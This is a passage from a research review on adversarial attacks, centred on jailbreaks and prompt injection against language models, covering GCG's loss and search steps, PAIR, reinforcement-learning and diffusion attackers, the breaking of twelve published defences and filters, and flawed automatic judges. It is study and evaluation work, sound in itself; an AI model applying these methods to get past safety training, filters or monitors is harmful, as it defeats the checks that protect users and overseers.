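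To make attacks less likely, Raff and colleagues suggest that companies require a credit card before anyone can send queries, add hand-written rules, and retrain the model regularly so that old attacks stop working. Companies can also have people check a random sample of the model's decisions to help estimate how common attacks are.

Raff and colleagues applied this reasoning to eight published cases and thought ordinary security measures could have reduced the risk in most of them. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people) to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office. They obtained $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues recommend fingerprints or registration in person as safer ways to confirm identity.

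The paper still recommends considering robust models for governments, banks and other valuable targets, and for companies that supply models to many customers. Robust models also become more useful after a security breach, or when a company ships its model to users. In both situations, an attacker may well have white-box access.

### How attackers can get full access

Attackers can sometimes get a model's parameters without stealing them, because the developer has published the model or included it in a product. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Sun and colleagues that found that 41% of mobile apps using machine learning did nothing to protect their models. Anyone who installs one of these apps has a copy of the model and can try to extract it.

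Security products can have the same weakness. In another of Raff and colleagues' cases, researchers reverse engineered Cylance's antivirus software, which anyone could install at home, and found a way to make malicious files look harmless. Raff and colleagues regard robust machine learning as one of the few workable remedies here, because the company could not keep attackers from getting the software.

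Attackers may also exploit a leak. One facial-recognition company exposed its code and training data to outsiders through a misconfigured web service. Raff and colleagues treat robustness as a second line of defence in such cases, since better security could have prevented the leak. But a company cannot be sure of preventing every leak, so white-box tests remain useful.

Partial access is probably much more common. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, 48.1% of respondents said they took a model from another organisation and trained it further on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can use it as a substitute for the finished system. But Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers.

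Attackers may also change their methods. Raff and colleagues expect that as companies improve their ordinary security, adversarial examples will eventually become the easiest way to attack them. Apruzzese and colleagues say nobody can rule out more capable attackers in the future, and they consider it appropriate to study attackers with perfect knowledge.

The evidence on real attackers is also several years old. The contest took place in 2021, the phishing pages date from 2022, Grosse and colleagues ran their survey in 2023, and all eight of Raff and colleagues' cases predate 2025. These sources support prioritizing simpler attacks at the time, but they cannot show whether attackers still preferred them in 2025 or 2026.

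## Language models: when full access no longer gives the strongest attack

The strongest known attacks on image classifiers usually compute gradients. On language models, attackers who only send text and read the replies now often do better than those who use gradients, even against models whose parameters anyone can download. Full access still cannot make an attacker weaker, but gradients add less than they do on image classifiers.

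Most attacks on language models are either jailbreaks, which get a model to produce content it should refuse, or prompt injections. A prompt injection hides instructions in material, such as an email, that the model reads while doing a task for someone else, so that the model carries out the attacker's task.

### Why gradients help less with text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 30,000 to 150,000 entries. It converts each token into a list of numbers and uses these lists to compute a probability for every token that could come next. An attacker with full access can compute the gradient with respect to the numbers representing each token, but has to replace whole tokens, and the gradient may poorly predict the effect of such a large change. Trying every combination is impossible, because a vocabulary of 30,000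 tokens allows more than 10⁸⁹ sequences of 20 tokens.

The attacker also has no exact loss to optimise, unlike someone who only wants to change an image's label. Rando and colleagues point out that no formula defines a harmful answer, because whether an answer is harmful depends on context and on who is judging. Attackers therefore optimise something they can measure, usually the probability that the model begins its answer by agreeing to the request, although a model can agree and then write something useless.

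Deployed systems add further obstacles. A company may use one classifier to block suspicious requests and another to replace harmful answers with a fixed refusal. An attacker without access to these classifiers cannot compute gradients through them. Even an attacker with access to every component cannot pass a gradient from the finished answer back to the prompt in the usual way, because the model picks tokens one at a time and each choice is discrete.

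These difficulties also affect how researchers check their tests. On images, an attack with no perturbation limit should always succeed. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) explains why this check doesn't carry over to language models. Attackers can already write any prompt they like, yet automatic attacks still often fail without a lot of human effort. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust.

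### Greedy coordinate gradient

The best-known white-box attack on language models is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced. It leaves the attacker's request as it is and adds a suffix, a short string of tokens that usually looks like gibberish. The attack searches for the suffix that minimises

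L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the whole input, including the suffix, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the agreeing opening the attacker wants. If the opening has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the probability of the whole opening is 0.09 and the loss is about 2.4.

With Zou and colleagues' settings, the suffix has 20 tokens and each step works as follows:

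1. Run one backward pass to estimate how the loss would change if any token in the suffix were replaced by any other token in the vocabulary.
2. Keep the 256 most promising replacements at each of the 20 positions, which gives 5,120 possible changes.
3. Pick 512 of these at random and run the model on each to get the true loss.
4. Make the change with the lowest loss and start again.

A run of 500 steps takes 500 backward passes and 256,000 forward passes. The gradient is used only to shortlist candidates, and the forward passes are used to choose among them. Rando and colleagues describe this kind of optimisation as extremely inefficient and close to random search.

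How an attack chooses which positions to change greatly affects its success rate. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG tests replacements across the whole suffix. With the same number of candidates per step, GCG made the open-weight chat model Vicuna-7B produce an exact harmful string in 88% of cases, and AutoPrompt did so in 25%.

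When GCG optimised a separate suffix for each request, it got harmful answers to 99% of requests from Vicuna-7B but only 56% from Llama-2-7B-Chat. By contrast, a white-box attack on an undefended image classifier typically reduces its accuracy to zero. Zou and colleagues then optimised a single suffix for 25 requests, and it worked on 84% of 100 new requests to the same Llama model. Working suffixes therefore existed for most requests, which suggests that many of the earlier failures occurred because the search was weak rather than because the model was robust.

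### GCG suffixes on other models

Zou and colleagues also computed suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, another family of open-weight models, and sent them to the commercial models of 2023. The table gives the share of 388 harmful requests that each model answered.

| Target | Request alone | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
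| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

People usually quote the last column, but it gives the attacker four attempts at each request. Zou and colleagues suggest that GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna learned from ChatGPT's answers, which would make it a good substitute model. They also saw the same overfitting that affects transfer attacks on images. Success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the optimisation and then fell, although the loss on the substitutes never went back up.

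Later tests found much weaker transfer. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tried GCG suffixes on 13 open-weight models and measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful answers. Suffixes computed on Zou and colleagues' substitute models produced no average increase on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Developers had trained all three for safety using comparisons between better and worse answers. Models trained only to imitate examples of safe answers were much easier to attack.

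Suffixes did not transfer reliably even within one model family. Those computed on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. Direct attacks on the larger model raised its share of harmful answers by an average of only four percentage points.

Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They claim that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, not that such suffixes cannot exist. They also used a stricter judge, the safety classifier Llama Guard, where some earlier tests had looked for particular phrases in the answer.

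### Attacks that work through text alone

Attackers without the parameters can still improve their prompts. The easiest method is to try the request in ready-made templates, such as a role-play or an encoding, until one works. Attackers can also use a second language model, called the attacker model, to write the prompts. In Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), the attacker model receives the target's last answer and a judge's assessment of it, then rewrites the prompt.

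With reinforcement learning, the attacker model generates prompts, receives a reward for those that work, and is updated to make similar prompts more likely. These updates use the attacker model's own gradients, so the attack doesn't require the target's gradients.

In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small attacker of this kind without querying the target. They rewarded it for lowering Llama Guard's confidence in the correct safety label, then used it on other language models. It needed fewer queries than PAIR in all six of their comparisons and drew fewer safe answers in four. Llama Guard also judged the final answers in some of these tests, so part of the gain could come from Llama Guard's errors, which the attacker had learned to exploit.

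Search methods leave the attacker model unchanged and keep a pool of prompts. At each step, the attacker model writes variations on a few of them, and scores determine which ones stay in the pool. People do much the same by hand, and they can change their whole approach when one idea fails.

### Twelve defences and 500 people

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used these methods on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work, and they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

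| How the defence works | Defence | Success of the automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the instructions around the input | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Changes the instructions around the input | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Trains the model on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Adds a filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | About 90% or more |
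| Adds a filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Relies on a secret test | MELON | 95% |

The remaining defence, Data Sentinel, tries to detect inputs that switch the model to a different task. The attack made the model perform the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. PIGuard resisted attack best, but with this filter Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it.

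Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommend methods that work directly on text. Their own experiments provide little evidence on this, because they ran GCG on only one defence, RPO. GCG succeeded 96% of the time, nearly as often as reinforcement learning at 98%. The recommendation is therefore based mainly on earlier experience with gradient attacks.

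The black-box attackers in these tests also had more information than most outsiders. The reinforcement-learning attacks on several defences used the probability that the target assigned to particular text, and the search attack on filters had access to the filter's confidence score. Knowing the design of a defence also helped. For example, MELON runs the model a second time with a different task and compares the results. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know this and 95% when the attacker had the details, which made it an adaptive attack in the usual sense, though it used no gradients.

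More than 500 people also took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. Nasr and colleagues compared them with the search attack on 29 combinations of model, defence and task. On each combination, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of the combinations within 800 queries.

The comparison favors people because it counts the whole crowd as one attacker and gives the search a single run. Only three participants tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two. Most individual attempts failed, and in the MELON challenge at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded against any model.

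Rando and colleagues conclude from results like these that the strongest attacks used to come from white-box optimisation but now often come from human experts. They see this as a problem for defenders, who can no longer run a standard program to find a model's worst case. Many successful attacks use role-play, persuasion or long conversations, which nobody knows how to write as a loss function.

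### What an attack costs

A success rate doesn't show how much work an attack takes, and one GCG step needs far more computation than one rewritten prompt. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared attacks by the number of arithmetic operations they use. They estimate the cost of a forward pass as

C ≈ 2 · N · L

where N is the number of parameters and L is the number of tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a prompt of 100 tokens, that is 1.4 trillion operations, or 1.4 TFLOPs. Their version of GCG tests 128 candidates per step, and they count the gradient calculation as three more forward passes. One step therefore takes about 131 × 1.4, or 183 TFLOPs, before the model writes an answer and a judge reads it.

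The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

| Attack | Computation to reach 50% success | Success within ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 399.7 TFLOPs | 73% |
| Attacker model (PAIR) | 38.9 TFLOPs | 97% |
| Templates | 22.8 TFLOPs | 94% |

GCG took about ten times as much computation as the attacker model and 18 times as much as the templates. But Ehghaghi and colleagues stopped every attack after ten steps, and GCG normally runs for about 500 steps with 512 candidates in each. By the same formula, a normal run on this model would take about 360,000 TFLOPs, so GCG used roughly half a percent of its usual computation in the study. The results show which attack succeeds with the least computation in the first ten steps, but not how often GCG succeeds in a normal run.

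The published totals also look too low. The judge has 8 billion parameters and, according to the paper, reads an average of at least 1,800 tokens per answer. One judgement should then take about 29 TFLOPs, which is more than the total reported for the template attack. Counting the judge in full would narrow the gap in compute between the attacks, although GCG would still use the most.

Ehghaghi and colleagues found that GCG needed much more computation to attack larger models. The computation needed to reach 50% success rose 20-fold between the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, compared with 2.8-fold for template attacks. Much of the rise for GCG follows from the formula used to calculate computation, in which each pass through a model about 15 times as large takes about 15 times as much.

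They also tried GCG suffixes from a smaller model on Qwen3-8B, and 15% worked. The paper lists the source of the suffixes as Tulu3-8B-DPO in its description of the experiment but as Qwen2.5-0.5B in its results, so the 15% is not evidence of how the substitute's size or family affects transfer.

### A black-box attack as a standard test

In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) want a standard test for language models that serves the same purpose as AutoAttack for image classifiers but needs only black-box access. Their attack is called Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO).

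The attacker is a diffusion language model, which fills in blanks in a text instead of writing from left to right. It generates 32-token prompts, the target answers them, and a judge scores how harmful each answer is. The researchers pair prompts whose answers scored high with prompts whose answers scored low, then train the attacker to prefer the higher-scoring prompt in each pair. They repeat this for several rounds, using the improved attacker to generate new prompts each time.

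In the main comparison, each attack could get up to 512 answers from the target per request. The table shows the share of 60 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded, according to the judge. The last three targets are versions of Llama 3 with added defences. IHO trained on these 60 requests, but its results on 40 new ones were similar.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | Best other attack | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
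| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% | 83% | 92% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 33% | 73% | 73% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0% | 5% | 32% | 62% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10% | 5% | 22% | 55% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 2% | 15% | 42% | 57% |

GCG did slightly better than PAIR on Qwen2.5-7B, the same model on which it had seemed weak and resource-intensive in Ehghaghi and colleagues' ten-step test. With a larger budget, the white-box attack was competitive on models without defences. It almost always failed on the defended models, even though the researchers had full access to the parameters and gradients.

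This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access, because the two methods also have different goals. GCG optimizes for a reply that begins by agreeing, while IHO optimizes the harmfulness score itself, so the difference in results may come from the goal rather than the kind of access. Equal numbers of answers also don't mean equal computation. GCG needs many forward passes between answers, while IHO requires training an attacker with 8 billion parameters, though that training is shared across all 60 requests.

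IHO can attack a whole system, including its filters. GCG cannot run end to end on a system with an added filter, so its results for those models are blank. Limbach and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model available to them only through its provider's service, which has an undisclosed filter. With 128 attempts per request, an attacker trained on that service succeeded on 85% of requests, and one trained on an open-weight Qwen model succeeded on 92.5%. The two older attacks they tried succeeded on 22.5% and 27.5%.

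The researchers had planned to test OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account during early experiments, even though they had a grant for this kind of research. Outsiders can therefore find it hard to run a standard black-box test on a closed model, even when the test is technically feasible.

### Errors by automatic judges

To calculate these rates, researchers must decide which answers are harmful. People are too slow and expensive to check hundreds of thousands of answers, so researchers use another language model as the judge. Limbach and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that judges had overstated success rates by up to 213%. In the worst case, the reported rate was about 3.1 times the corrected one, so a reported 63% would mean about 20%.

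The correction itself involves an assumption. The researchers estimated the judge's precision p, the share of answers judged harmful that a person also considered harmful. If the judge flagged K answers to one request, they put the chance that at least one was truly harmful at

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If the judge's precision is 30%, the chance that at least one flag is correct is 30% for one flagged answer and 83% for five. The 83% figure holds only if the judge's mistakes are independent. A judge that misunderstands a request may be wrong about all five answers, and then the corrected rate is still too high. A single author also did all the labelling, though without knowing which attack or defence had produced each answer. IHO stayed well ahead of the two attacks in the check.

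*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined the problem using 6,642 human-labelled answers from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. One automatic judge had already marked every answer as harmful, but people agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper's text gives this share as 78%, but its counts and its description of the scores point to 22%.) Four other judges then classified a selection in which half the answers were truly harmful, and on average did only slightly better than chance.

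That result doesn't mean judges are usually wrong, because the researchers left out answers that the first judge had marked as safe, most of which were plain refusals that any judge would recognise. The remaining answers were harder to judge, but they decide an attack's success rate, since an attack gets credit only for answers that a judge marks as harmful.

Attacks that make many attempts benefit most when a judge mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones. Suppose the judge does this with 1% of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent. An attack that never produces anything harmful would still appear to succeed on 63% of requests after 100 attempts, and on more than 99% after 512. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this effect in Best-of-N, which makes random changes to a prompt and may try up to 10,000 versions.

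An attack that learns from a score can also exploit flaws in that score. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker found that repeating a string many times earned a high score without showing anything about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand, which makes their success rates more trustworthy than most. The rates in Ehghaghi and colleagues' study, by contrast, depend on one automatic judge, whose errors the study lists as a limitation.

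### Why the strongest attacks moved

Researchers give several reasons for the shift towards black-box attacks, which explain different parts of it. The simplest is that companies don't publish the parameters of most leading models, so anyone who wants to study those models has to use a black-box attack. This explains what researchers choose to work on, but not why GCG does worse than IHO on defended Llama models, where the researchers had full access.

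Weak text optimisers explain more of that gap. GCG can only estimate the effect of replacing whole tokens, and it optimises for an opening that may not lead to a harmful answer. White-box attacks can use a better goal, as in GCG-REINFORCE, a variant of GCG that uses a judge's feedback in the search. A fair test of how much access matters would give a white-box and a black-box attack the same goal and amount of computation, but none of these studies does that.

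Attackers can also now use language models that write fluent, varied prompts. Nasr and colleagues' search attack, for example, relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the IHO experiments suggest that the ability to write such prompts is not enough. By the judge's count, the same diffusion model succeeded on 32% of requests to the Circuit Breakers model before any training, and on 62% after it had learned from the target's answers.

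Researchers also favor black-box attacks because attacking a complete system, with its filters and hidden instructions, shows them more about what customers could do than attacking the bare model. Schwinn and colleagues worry that this preference has gone too far, and that researchers now value record success rates on proprietary models above results that others can repeat and compare.

The evidence best supports a combination of reasons for the shift towards black-box attacks. Researchers wanted to study closed models and produce practically relevant results, and because gradient search worked poorly on text, they lost less by giving up the gradient than they would have on images. Recent white-box results suggest that much of this weakness is not permanent.

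### What white-box research still offers

*Claudini* (2026) reports that better algorithms can make gradient attacks on text much stronger. The researchers gave AI agents a library of more than 30 published white-box attacks, a fixed computing budget and a script that scored new attempts. With little human involvement, the agents wrote new attack algorithms, tested them and built on the results.

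| Target | Best existing method | Best method from the agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a safety filter | 48% | 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, trained to resist prompt injection | 82% | 100% |

The agents developed the winning attack on Meta-SecAlign using three smaller, unrelated models and random target text. Most of the progress came from combining and tuning existing ideas, so human researchers had missed a lot of improvement they could have made. Without the library, the same agents did much worse.

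Both tasks suit gradient methods. The filter returns a verdict, and the attack on Meta-SecAlign had to make the model output one particular word. In each case the attacker knew which text to aim for and had an exact loss, as in an attack on an image classifier. *Claudini* therefore weakens the claim that text optimisers are bound to be poor, but it doesn't solve the problem of defining harm. It also needed a lot of compute. Each attack on the filter used up to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 300,000 TFLOPs, which is close to the compute used by a normal GCG run on a 7-billion-parameter model.

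White-box tests can also reveal faults that black-box tests miss. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. The training reduced PAIR's success within ten steps from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%, so a developer who ran only PAIR would have concluded that the model had become safer. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to refuse harmful requests in ordinary language, which left it exposed to the odd strings of tokens that GCG produces.

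Gradients are also more useful when a model accepts images, because the attacker can use projected gradient descent again. Jain and colleagues explain that many multimodal models process images with a separately trained component, and that the whole system inherits that component's weaknesses. Adversarial examples made for ordinary image classifiers can mislead the component too.

Someone who downloads a model and wants harmful text from it doesn't need to compute a suffix. They can train the copy further until it stops refusing, which Rando and colleagues treat as a strictly stronger kind of attack. Further training doesn't help with prompt injection, because the victim runs the model and the attacker controls only part of its input. But if the victim uses a published model, the attacker can compute the injected text on an identical copy, with full access to the gradients.

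Open-weight models also let researchers build on one another's results. Schwinn and colleagues recommend that academic researchers concentrate on these models, set narrower goals that they can measure exactly, and use shared leaderboards like those for image classifiers.
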